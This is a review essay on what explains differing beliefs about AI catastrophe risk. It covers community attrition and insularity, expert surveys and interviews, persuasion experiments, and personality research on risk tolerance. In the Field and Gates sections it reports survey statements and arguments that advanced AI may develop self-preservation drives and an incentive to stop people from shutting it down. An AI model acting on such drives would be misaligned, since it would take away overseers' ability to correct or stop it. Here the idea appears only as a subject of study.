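A community could also become more worried because its less worried members leave faster. Suppose 100 people join and half of them put AI first. If 10% of that half and 20% of the other half leave each year, about 46 people remain after five years, and 64% of them put AI first. Hurford and Barnett found that members who had joined by 2013 favoured AI more than newcomers did, and they took this as a sign that exposure changes minds, but the same pattern could have arisen if members who favoured AI less were more likely to leave.

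There are some signs of dissatisfaction among effective altruists with the movement's focus on AI. Moss, Elsey and Sleegers surveyed 398 effective altruists in the winter of 2023–24 (*Updates on Community Health Survey Results*). Of the 304 who gave reasons for being dissatisfied, 16% rated too much focus on AI and other long-term risks as a very important reason. Among all respondents, 39% had become less engaged over the past year and 29% more engaged. But the movement was recovering from the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of its main donors, and the published figures don't show whether critics of the focus on AI were the ones becoming less engaged. In the 2024 EA Survey, members who gave AI a low priority were about as likely as others to expect to stay. People who had already left could not be counted, so departures may matter more than these figures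 suggest.

Researchers could use competitive fellowships to separate these explanations. MATS rejects most of its applicants, and those who narrowly miss a place should resemble those who narrowly get one. Researchers could ask both groups to estimate the probability of catastrophe when they apply and again two years later. If the fellows' estimates rose more, the likely cause would be the programme and the contacts it brings. Following up with everyone who leaves the field would show how much departures contribute.

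### The charge of a closed culture

Some critics think the communities create their own agreement. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe a community whose recruitment and research reinforce each other through web forums, careers advice, forecasting, safety papers and prize competitions. They imagine a computer science student who joins a reading group, discovers the forums, chooses a career to reduce AI risk and takes a job building language models. The same community supplies the student's reading, career advice and professional audience.

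Transformer gives examples of how this might keep outsiders away. Researchers must earn the trust of existing members to join the AI Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, and working on alignment professionally isn't enough. When David Krueger, an AI professor, asked safety researchers why they don't publish at the usual venues, they told him that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Agreement among people who read and fund one another is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view independently.

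Defenders can reply that specialists in any subject form a community, and Transformer concedes that silos are common among experts. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) analysed 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and classed authors by the keywords in their work. They found that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, while the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2%.

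About 27% of the authors in this network worked only on safety and 22% only on ethics, so both groups chose co-authors from their own group around three times as often as random pairing would suggest. Part of this comes from the method, because people who write a paper together share its keywords. The bias affects both groups, though, so safety researchers don't look much more closed than the ethics researchers who often criticise them. Co-authorship data can't show how people form beliefs, and conference papers don't cover the forums and shared houses that are Transformer's main concern.

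The spread of opinion is a better argument against the charge of groupthink, because a culture that punished dissent should produce more uniform answers. Summit attendees' answers ran from 5% to 95%, and effective altruists disagree about whether AI deserves its place in the movement. But nobody in the published Summit data answered below 5%, so members may argue freely about how large the danger is while still assuming that it is substantial.

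People outside these communities face social pressure too. According to Krueger, most academics dismissed concern about existential risk as "very fringe" until recently. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for discussion of its downsides. This is one anonymous account, but the double standard it describes would make optimism look more common than it is. For *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Tech Policy Press interviewed the editors of the journal issue that contains Ahmed and colleagues' paper. They think a few industrialists' wealth and ideology limit what people can say in mainstream computer science.

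Accelerationists could become a closed group in the same ways. People who are hopeful about AI may be drawn to companies and investors that profit from fast AI development, hear mostly from each other and lose touch with colleagues who grow worried. None of the surveys described here sampled accelerationists as a group, so they can't show whether this happens. Testing it would require knowing what accelerationists believed before they joined, who pays them and why people leave, just as it would for the safety community.

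## Interviews and experiments on exposure to the arguments for risk

AI safety researchers know the arguments for catastrophic risk better than other AI researchers, and they worry about it far more. The arguments may have persuaded them, but people who are already uneasy about AI also have more reason to read about how it could go wrong, so the worry may have come first. If the arguments caused the worry, researchers who dismiss the danger should become more concerned after encountering them in an article or lecture, whereas if the worry came first, most should keep their views.

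### What Field's experts knew

Field emailed his survey to 1,090 people and got 111 answers. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning, on a scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well".

| Safety concept | Meaning | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment problem | How to make AI pursue what its designers intend | 33% |
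| Scalable oversight | How to supervise AI that is more capable than people | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | Systems with different goals would seek the same means | 63% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% |

Field's abstract reports that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the body of the paper, 21% is the share who knew the idea "well" or "a fair amount". About 16% more knew a little, and the remaining 63% includes people who had heard the term but knew nothing more. The abstract therefore understates the experts' familiarity with the idea, although most of them did know very little about it.

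The experts also rated their agreement with nine statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| People overstate catastrophic risks from AI | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
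| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Field sees two worldviews in the answers. On the "AI as a controllable tool" view, future systems will have no goals of their own, people can switch off any that misbehave, and warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. Respondents who leaned towards this view tended to want AGI sooner. On the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" view, advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

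The two clusters group statements, not people. Field found them by checking which answers correlated, and the weakest correlations he kept explain only about 6% of the variance, so many respondents must have mixed the two views. The statements also depend on one another logically, since someone who thinks AI will never have goals has little reason to doubt that the off switch will work.

Respondents who knew the safety literature leaned towards the agent view. Of those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the others (a correlation of roughly −0.22). Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% believed that AIs will be mere tools, compared with 41% of the others, but this correlation of about −0.1 is too small to be significant in a sample of this size. Field suggests that much scepticism about AI safety comes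 from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises.

A handful of safety researchers could have produced most of this pattern. The survey included about ten at most, the majority from one fellowship, and their averages in the table are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven rated the statements. They strongly disagreed that people overstate the risks, so being a safety researcher correlated with agreement at about −0.4. Suppose that being a safety researcher also correlated at 0.5 with knowing about instrumental convergence, and that knowledge and opinion were unrelated among everyone else. The correlation between knowledge and opinion across the whole sample would then be −0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2, close to the −0.23 that Field found. To show that knowledge matters outside the safety community, Field would need to report the correlation without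 the safety researchers.

Experts can also know an argument without knowing its name. About half of them (51%) agreed that self-preservation drives would emerge in advanced AI, although only 37% knew even a little about instrumental convergence, the standard reason for expecting such drives. Academics agreed with that statement almost as much as safety researchers did. The two groups disagreed much more about whether anyone could turn such a system off and whether AGI is close enough to matter. Teaching academics the term might therefore change few minds, because many already accept the conclusion and reject a different step in the case for catastrophic risk.

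### Gates's conversations with 97 researchers

In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Nearly all of them had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML the year before. Gates presented two arguments. The alignment argument was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and the shutdown argument was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off. Each concluded that this is dangerous. Of the 95 researchers who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point, and 55 of the 91 who responded to the shutdown argument said the same of it.

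In *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, Gates counted researchers as sympathetic if they called both arguments valid, then looked for characteristics that predicted sympathy. The strongest predictor was university rank. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic, with a Spearman's rho (a correlation between rank orders) of −0.37 among the 67 researchers with the necessary data. The correlation is negative because the best university has rank 1. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were also more likely to believe that AGI will happen (rho = −0.27, n = 71).

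A correlation of −0.37 would explain about 14% of the variance in ranks, far more than employer or gender explained in the large surveys. But with 67 people, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.14 to −0.56. Gates did not correct for multiple tests. The p-value of 0.0018 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for up to 27 tests, but comparing ten questions with seven personal characteristics already requires 70. The strongest of many correlations in a small sample is usually an overestimate, so the link with university rank should be tested in a new sample before anyone relies on it.

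If the link is real, it may be because leading universities have more people who work on AI safety, so their researchers heard the arguments earlier from colleagues they respect. These researchers may also see more of the most advanced systems, or they may be more used to accepting that an argument is valid while doubting that it matters in practice.

Researchers who rejected the arguments had a lower h-index on average. A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each. AI Impacts' 2023 survey, which had far more respondents, found almost no relation between citations and how likely respondents thought a catastrophe was. Both results can be right, because a person can call an argument valid and still think a catastrophe is very unlikely.

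Researchers who had heard of AI safety or alignment before the interview were somewhat more likely to be sympathetic to the arguments for risk. Gates describes this pattern as weak but fairly robust. Age and sector made little difference, although industry and early-career researchers seemed more worried in AI Impacts' 2022 data. People in reinforcement learning, where systems learn by trial and error to maximise a reward, tended to be more receptive than people in computer vision, but Gates calls the comparisons between subfields "chaotic" and warns against trusting them. If the difference is real, it may be because a system that pursues a reward looks more like an agent than one that labels photographs does.

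Researchers who didn't expect AGI were rarely concerned, a pattern the University College London survey also suggests. Expecting AGI was not enough by itself, because many researchers who expected it still rejected at least one of the arguments. Some thought designers would choose a better objective or human oversight would catch the problem. Others considered misuse the bigger danger. These researchers had just heard the case for concern from someone who knew it well, so their scepticism can't be explained by never having encountered it.

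Sympathy for the arguments also did little to predict who would act on them. Only three of the 97 already worked on alignment, and 13 more expressed some interest. When Gates asked whether they would take up such work, many seemed to consider whether it fitted their current projects and skills. A computer vision researcher who finds both arguments sound may still not know how to work on the risks they describe.

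Five or six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to take new action at work. None of those 12 had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview.

The 51% is high for a single conversation, but the email asked only whether there had been a lasting effect, not what it was, so the figure does not show how many researchers became more worried. An interviewee could truthfully answer yes after deciding that the case for danger was weaker than they had assumed, or after learning what "alignment" means. People who had rejected the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than people who had accepted it. Some interviewees may also have said yes to be kind to an interviewer they had liked. There was also no comparison group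 of similar researchers who were not interviewed, some of whom would have changed their minds over the same months.

Gates could not predict who would be affected, and neither sympathy nor expectations about AGI helped. The best predictor was whether people had said during the interview that they had changed their minds, which had a correlation of 0.49 with a lasting effect. This suggests that people were consistent, but both measures are self-reports, and Gates tended not to ask the earlier question when people seemed frustrated.

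### A worried audience at Harvard

Asking people for their estimates immediately before and after they hear the arguments avoids relying on their memory of their earlier views. Kestin and Soares did this at the Harvard talk in March 2026. Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising counterarguments he had collected from colleagues, and the audience had the last 13 minutes.

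The average estimate among the 89 people who completed both questionnaires rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine moved to a higher band, six moved to a lower one and 54 stayed in the same band. Newcomers to the subject moved the most.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
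| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares found no significant relation between people's earlier exposure to the arguments and their estimates before the talk. Afterwards, people who had known less beforehand tended to give higher estimates (rho = −0.25). These results count against the explanation that the arguments work on people who haven't heard them and that the others had already raised their estimates in the same way. If hearing the arguments permanently raised estimates by 12 points, the people who knew them best should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. The effect of a persuasive talk may fade, or people may meet good counterarguments as they read further. The groups may also have differed in other ways, since everyone had chosen to come.

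That choice is evidence that worry can come before exposure to the arguments. The newcomers had heard only a little about the arguments, yet they arrived roughly as worried as people who had heard a great deal. An evening about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* probably attracts people who already find the title plausible. If we first met the same audience a year later, after more talks and reading, they would know the arguments and be very worried, and we might wrongly attribute all of their worry to the arguments.

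Even the immediate rise of six points may overstate how much people were persuaded. The study had no comparison group, and people who have just listened to a speaker may feel pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people filled in only the first questionnaire. If none of them changed their estimate, the average rise across everyone who started would be about 4.4 points.

### Tests on the public

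A comparison group lets researchers separate the effect of an argument's content from other changes in people's answers. Suppose the average risk estimate rises from 20% to 26% among people who read about AI takeover, and from 20% to 23% among people who read something irrelevant. The argument then accounts for three percentage points, and the other three come from being asked twice, guessing what the researcher wants or answering carelessly.

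AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a poll in which members of the US public estimated the chance that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated it again. In the main round of about 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% did not change it. The average increase was about 1.3 percentage points. If people were equally likely to raise or lower their estimates, a split at least this uneven would occur about 6 or 7% of the time.

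One of the eleven arguments was a dummy. It was introduced as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants found it the third most compelling. It came third from bottom at raising estimates of the risk, but AI Impacts thought that overall it looked much like the others. The argument that did worst was an appeal to expert opinion, which mentioned that experts give extinction a substantial chance, such as 5%. One reader of the results suggested a good explanation, which is that the experts' number may have pulled down participants' own estimates, which had averaged 24% beforehand.

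In an earlier round, each argument came with counterarguments, and 21 people lowered their estimates while seven raised them. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments, estimates moved upward overall. AI Impacts describes the polls as small and scrappy, and it changed the materials between rounds instead of randomising them. Still, the reversal suggests that a few more sentences can undo the effect of a brief argument.

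Headlines have had a clearer effect. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to see five headlines and opening lines about existential risk, present harms or AI's benefits, or to a control group that saw none. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to test many outcomes and publish only the favorable results.

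Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Both increases remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. On a ten-point version of the scale, the increase was 0.31 and was not significant after correction. Hoes and Gilardi noticed a flaw in their capability question, which asked how likely AI was to cause a problem "or be capable of" causing it. A higher rating could therefore mean that someone had become more convinced that AI could destroy humanity without thinking it any more likely to happen.

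The headlines contained little reasoning, so this experiment tests the effect of exposure to the idea of catastrophe more than to the arguments that it could happen. Participants may have changed their answers because the subject was fresh in their minds or because a newspaper seemed to take it seriously. The headlines didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms, which participants continued to rate as more likely than existential ones.

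Longer reading also seems to change opinions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US adults to packets of articles and analysed the answers of 815 people who passed a comprehension test. Most read neutral explanations of AI, and whether these described AI in human terms made little or no difference to their opinions. The 97 who read excerpts about catastrophic and other severe harms changed their views substantially. Hou and colleagues included this "Doomsday" packet to check that a single session could change opinions at all. The result shows that it can, at least for an hour and among members of the public who are paid to read carefully.

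A change in belief may not lead to action. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) reports a test of messages on 1,063 people in which existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising every demographic group. Risks to jobs and children had the most potential. An argument could therefore raise someone's estimate of extinction risk and still be less likely to make them call a politician than a story about chatbots in schools.

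### Field's experiment and the ranking of designs

Of these researchers, only Field ran a randomised experiment on AI experts. Halfway through his survey, each respondent read one of four texts. The first was an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher. The second was Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which warns about several technologies, and the third was a vivid scenario of the near future from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. The control text was a *WIRED* article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents then rated the nine statements again.

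Readers became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The four texts produced similar reactions, though readers rated Russell's the most convincing and objected to some of the others. One respondent dismissed a text as "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and another objected to naive extrapolation from a graph. Field thinks the shifts were small because readers' worldviews were already settled. He cites a distinction by the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt between an engineering approach, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical one, which reasons about the limiting case of very advanced systems. Someone who takes the engineering approach may give little weight to a thought experiment until they see the failure it describes in a working model.

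The experiment was too small to show that experts are hard to persuade. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 per text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.9 points, the difference between a text and the control would have had to exceed about half a point to be significant. That is roughly twice the effect of Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, so Field's texts could have had as large an effect as the headlines without the experiment detecting it. The 24 people who dropped out could also have been the ones who found the reading most irritating.

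The table ranks the studies by how well their designs support the claim that exposure causes concern, with the strongest first.

| Study | Compared with | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, headlines | Random group with no headlines | 10,800 members of the public | +0.25 to +0.28 on a five-point capability scale |
| Hou and colleagues, reading packets | Random groups with neutral packets | 815 members of the public | Substantial shift among 97 readers of warnings |
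| Field, short texts | Random group with a control article | 87 AI experts | Slight shift, not significant |
| AI Impacts, short arguments | Readers of an irrelevant argument | About 500 members of the public | +1.3 percentage points |
| Kestin and Soares, talk | The same people beforehand | 89 attendees | +6.4 percentage points |
| Gates, interviews | Nobody | 82 AI researchers | 51% reported a lasting effect |
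| Field, familiarity | Experts who knew less | 111 AI experts | r = −0.23 with thinking risks overstated |

Field's experiment ranks third because random assignment is a strength, but its sample is so small that the result is very weak evidence. The two studies ranked above it are good evidence that reading about catastrophe can raise concern in the short run, though the people at Harvard who knew the subject best changed their views least. Both studies are much weaker evidence about AI researchers, who know more about the technology and have often formed a view already.

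The effects are also small compared with the disagreement they might explain. In Field's study, safety researchers and academics were 1.7 points apart on whether people overstate the risks. That is nearly seven times the effect of the headlines, which was measured on a separate five-point scale. Years of reading could have a larger effect than five headlines, or later reading could add little to the effect of the first article. None of the experiments followed people long enough to tell. Forecasters have debated AI risk for months, a far longer exposure than in any of these experiments.

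People who have long been exposed to the arguments can still disagree. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers about automated AI research. Nearly all had thought about the subject professionally, and all but two were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as its natural consequence. But they disagreed about when it might happen, how fast it would be and whether governments should set limits that AI developers must not cross.

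A better experiment would offer several weeks of reading and discussion to AI researchers who had not sought it out, choose at random who takes part first, and ask everyone for a probability of catastrophe a year later. The reading should include the best objections, since AI Impacts' participants moved in the opposite direction when they saw some. Recording who declines would also help. If those researchers are much less worried than the ones who accept, that would show directly how much concern affects who hears the arguments.

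## Personality research on risk tolerance and sensation seeking

People who know the arguments about AI catastrophe equally well can still disagree, so temperament may explain some of the disagreement. A popular claim is that AI attracts thrill-seekers who dismiss danger, and a related one is that people who fear AI are anxious by nature. Psychologists have measured both traits for decades, but rarely in people who build AI.

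### How psychologists measure an appetite for risk

Sensation seeking is the appetite for new and intense experiences and the willingness to take risks to have them. In 1964, the psychologist Marvin Zuckerman published a questionnaire to measure it. The version in common use has 40 pairs of statements. Respondents pick the statement in each pair that describes them better and score a point for each sensation-seeking choice. One pair consists of "I sometimes like to do things that are a little frightening" and a statement that sensible people avoid danger.

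The questionnaire has four subscales of ten items each. The descriptions below follow Zuckerman's definitions, as quoted in *Sensation seeking* (2018). The examples paraphrase items in *Polygenic Risk Profiles and the Manifestations of Alcohol Use Disorder*, a study that used the scale.

| Subscale | What it covers | A high scorer would rather |
|---|---|---|
| Thrill and adventure seeking | Sports and physical activities with unusual sensations | Do something slightly frightening than play safe |
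| Experience seeking | Novelty through music, travel or an unconventional life | Explore a strange city alone than follow a guide |
| Disinhibition | Excitement through parties, sex and alcohol | Go to a wild party than a quiet one |
| Boredom susceptibility | Dislike of routine and predictable people | Get out than spend time at home |

Only the thrill and adventure seeking subscale is mainly about physical danger. A restless traveller with full marks for experience seeking and boredom susceptibility, and none for anything else, scores 20 out of 40. A skydiver who loves wild parties but is otherwise happy with routine gets the same total, although only the skydiver fits the popular idea of a thrill-seeker.

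*A Domain-Specific Risk-Taking (DOSPERT) scale for adult populations* (Blais and Weber, 2006) presents a version of a scale that separates risks by area of life: ethics, money, health and safety, social life, and recreation. Its 30 activities include taking a skydiving class, investing a tenth of one's income in a new business, and disagreeing with an authority figure. People rate from 1 to 7 how likely they would be to do each one, and then how risky it seems. The second rating helps distinguish people who would skydive because they think it is safe from those who think it is risky but don't mind.

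When Blais and Weber gave the scale to 359 adults, risk taking varied about seven times as much between areas of one person's life as between people. Some of that variation is probably common to everyone, since most people are more willing to argue with their boss than to have an affair. But Blais and Weber also cite research in which bungee jumpers were cautious with money and managers took different risks with their company's money than with their own. A developer's taste for rock climbing is therefore poor evidence of how they would treat a danger to everyone else.

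Economists tend to prefer tasks with real money to questionnaires. A typical lottery task offers a choice between a certain sum and a coin flip that pays $100 or nothing. The experimenter raises the certain sum in steps and notes when the person stops gambling. The flip is worth $50 on average, so a person who would settle for $30 is risk-averse, and one who holds out for $60 is risk-seeking. In another common task, people pump up a simulated balloon, earning money with each pump but losing it all if the balloon bursts.

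### Self-reports and behaviour barely agree

If risk tolerance were a single trait, these methods would identify mostly the same people as risk tolerant. Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits* by giving 39 measures to 1,507 adults aged 20 to 36 in Basel and Berlin. The measures included Zuckerman's subscales, DOSPERT, several lottery tasks, and questions about how often people smoked, drank, gambled and took other real risks.

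Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, later pooled data on 358 measures from 579,114 people. The table gives the average correlations from both studies.

| Measures compared | Frey and colleagues | Bagaïni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reported attitudes with each other | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| Reported risky activities with each other | 0.18 | 0.21 |
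| Behavioural tasks with each other | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Attitudes with activities | 0.13 | About 0.1 or less |
| Attitudes with tasks | 0.06 | About 0.1 or less |
| Activities with tasks | 0.03 | About 0.1 or less |

A correlation of 0.06 between questionnaires and tasks is close to no agreement. If scores on both follow a bell curve, 52% of the people in the upper half on a questionnaire will also be in the upper half on a task, compared with 50% by chance.

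Noisy measurement explains only part of the gap. People who repeat a test after six months don't get exactly the same score, which limits how well the test can correlate with anything else. In Frey and colleagues' study, the average correlation between the first and second attempts was 0.68 for self-reported attitudes and 0.46 for tasks. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of these two figures, which raises it from 0.06 to about 0.11 (0.06 ÷ 0.56). Even perfectly precise versions of these measures would therefore correlate only weakly.

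Frey and colleagues trust the self-reports more than the tasks. People probably answer self-reports by recalling what they have done in real life. The outcome of a task depends on how the experimenter presents it, and the sums may be too small for people to care about. A general factor, which captures what the measures have in common, was very stable over six months (0.85 among the 109 people who took the tests twice). But it accounted for only about 19% of the variation across all the measures and almost none of the variation in the tasks.

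Calling someone "risk tolerant" is therefore a reasonable summary of how they see themselves. It only weakly predicts what they will do with money in a laboratory, and predicts slightly better whether they smoke or gamble. Nobody has checked how well it predicts their attitude to a danger that no one has experienced.

### How a trait could affect attitudes to AI

Risk tolerance could lower a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe, or it could make them more willing to accept the risk without changing their estimate. It could also influence which job they choose, and the job could then shape their views.

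Some evidence suggests that risk-tolerant people see less danger. *What are the key drivers to promote entrepreneurial intention* cites earlier work suggesting that people with a stronger tendency to take risks are more likely to underestimate them. In research that Blais and Weber describe, most people either took more risks in the areas of life where they saw less danger or showed no clear pattern. But that result compares different activities for the same person, so it doesn't show that bold people see less danger in everything. A climber may rate climbing as safe because they have done it many times, and nobody has similar experience with superintelligent AI.

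Acceptance is what "risk tolerance" means in the strict sense. Blais and Weber treat the willingness to do something as a trade-off between its perceived benefits and its perceived risks, and people differ in how much benefit they need in return for a given risk. A simple version of this model is:

willingness = benefit − (aversion × perceived risk)

Suppose two engineers, Nadia and Tom, both put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and rate the benefits of advanced AI at 20 points. Nadia subtracts one point for each percentage point of risk, and Tom subtracts four.

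| | Nadia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of catastrophe | 10% | 10% |
| Benefit | 20 | 20 |
| Aversion per percentage point | 1 | 4 |
| Willingness to go ahead | 20 − 10 = +10 | 20 − 40 = −20 |
| Highest risk they would accept | 20% | 5% |

Nadia wants to go ahead and Tom wants to stop, although they agree on all the facts. A new argument that raised both their estimates to 15% would change neither decision, but better safety methods that cut the risk to 4% would persuade Tom to go ahead.

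Nadia still isn't necessarily a thrill-seeker. Tom may subtract more points because he cares more about future generations, or because he thinks it wrong to gamble with the lives of people who haven't agreed to it. These are moral views that both a cautious driver and a keen skydiver could hold. Zuckerman's sensation-seeking trait also concerns risks that people take for the sake of a sensation, which a 10% chance of extinction in 30 years doesn't provide.

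Novelty is a more plausible attraction. A person who is easily bored might join an AI company because the work changes every month, then come to share their colleagues' views. An effect that works entirely through a job is likely to be very small. If sensation seeking correlated with working at an AI company at 0.2, and working there correlated with a lower p(doom) at 0.1, sensation seeking would correlate with a lower p(doom) at 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 0.04% of the variance. Even 0.1 may be too high for the effect of the job, because AI Impacts found the same median probability of catastrophe in industry and academia. Risk tolerance could also be linked to a higher p(doom), since leaving a secure career for a short grant in AI safety takes some tolerance for risk.

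These explanations predict different survey results.

| Effect of the trait | Estimates of p(doom) | Support for slowing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Lower among risk takers | Lower among risk takers, but not once people with the same p(doom) are compared |
| Acceptance | No difference | Lower among risk takers with the same p(doom) |
| Occupation | Differences between jobs, but none linked to the trait within a job | The same pattern |

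### Entrepreneurs and engineers

Researchers have studied risk tolerance much more in entrepreneurs than in engineers. *Personality Traits and Entrepreneurial Intentions* cites a meta-analysis in which entrepreneurs were more prone to take risks than managers. Stewart and Roth had reached that conclusion in 2001. In 2004, Miner and Raju pooled additional studies, which had used a scored sentence-completion test, and found that entrepreneurs avoided risk more than managers did. Stewart and Roth replied that the added data were of poor quality.

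This reversal is less surprising given that different measures of risk tolerance agree only weakly. Two teams can study the same occupation and reach opposite conclusions because they measured different things. The self-reports probably deserve more weight because they agree with one another most, but founders may describe themselves as bold because people expect it of them.

Other personality traits don't settle the dispute, because entrepreneurs' scores on some suggest more risk taking and on others suggest less. Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five: openness to experience, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness, and neuroticism, which is the tendency to feel anxiety and other negative emotions. According to *What stands behind the gender gap in entrepreneurship*, meta-analyses have found that entrepreneurs score higher than managers on openness and conscientiousness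 and lower on agreeableness and neuroticism. In Frey and colleagues' study, openness and low agreeableness were associated with more risk taking, and conscientiousness with less.

Most people who train AI models are employees, so a comparison of founders and managers may not apply to them. *Risk attitudes and personality traits of entrepreneurs and venture team members* is better suited because it divides roughly 900 people who worked in a shared building for new companies into entrepreneurs, hired leaders, inventor employees, and other employees. It also controls for age, gender, education, and industry experience. Without these controls, a young and mostly male engineering team could look like natural risk takers only because young men report taking more risks than other people.

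### Personality and attitudes to AI among the public

Most research on personality and AI measures whether the general public or students like AI. In *Attitudes towards AI*, Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024) gave 298 US adults a twelve-item questionnaire that combines beliefs about AI, feelings about it and intentions to use it. More agreeable people had more favourable attitudes (r = 0.22), perhaps because they are more trusting. Neuroticism made no significant difference. Age, gender and nine personality measures together explained 14% of the variance.

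The study also contains the closest available test of the claim about thrill-seekers. People who scored high on psychopathy, a trait that includes thrill-seeking and a lack of anxiety, were slightly less favourable to AI (r = −0.12), although Stein and colleagues had expected the opposite. The link almost disappeared when the analysis controlled for the other traits. Psychopathy also includes callousness and impulsive antisocial behaviour, so this is weak evidence about people who merely enjoy adventure, but it doesn't support the idea that they are especially relaxed about AI.

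Two studies in Asia measured positive and negative views of AI separately. *GAAIS-J* reports on Japanese respondents' attitudes to generative AI, and *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence* covers 253 students in China. The table lists their correlations beside those from the United States.

| People and attitude | Openness | Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
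|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, favourable overall | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Japanese respondents, positive views | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.21 | −0.17 |
| Japanese respondents, negative views | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.22 | 0.14 |
| Chinese students, positive views | 0.37 | −0.21 | 0.19 | −0.04 |
| Chinese students, negative views | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −0.26 |

Anxious people's views were slightly more negative than other people's in Japan and noticeably less negative in China. This may be a real difference between the groups, but it could also result from how the answers were scored. Some questionnaires reverse the scores for negative statements, so that a high number means fewer misgivings. If the Chinese scores were reversed in this way, the links with openness, agreeableness and neuroticism would all match the Japanese ones. Conscientiousness would still conflict, because it was associated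 with more positive views in Japan and less positive views in China.

Other results are also mixed. *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* found that agreeable students and anxious students were more negative about AI. Stein and colleagues found the opposite for agreeableness. In *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education*, neuroticism was associated with slightly more concern about privacy and security. Openness has the most consistent link with favourable views of AI, but it explains at most about 14% of the variance in any of these samples.

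Liking AI is also different from thinking it safe. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may still put the chance of extinction at 20%. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) describes the study closest to the question of catastrophe. That study asked about AI's large-scale impact, and more agreeable and less neurotic people tended to be more hopeful. Hedrih gives no effect sizes, so the links could be as small as the others.

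Anxiety could also make people worry more without making them think a catastrophe is more likely, so a link between neuroticism and fear of AI would not show that anxious people overestimate the danger.

### Measurements of people who work on AI safety

The best personality data on people in the field come from AE Studio, a company that works on alignment. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports the company's survey of about 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* compares them with about 250 effective altruists who did not do technical alignment work. Both groups answered questions about the Big Five, moral values, self-control, patience with money and their general appetite for risk.

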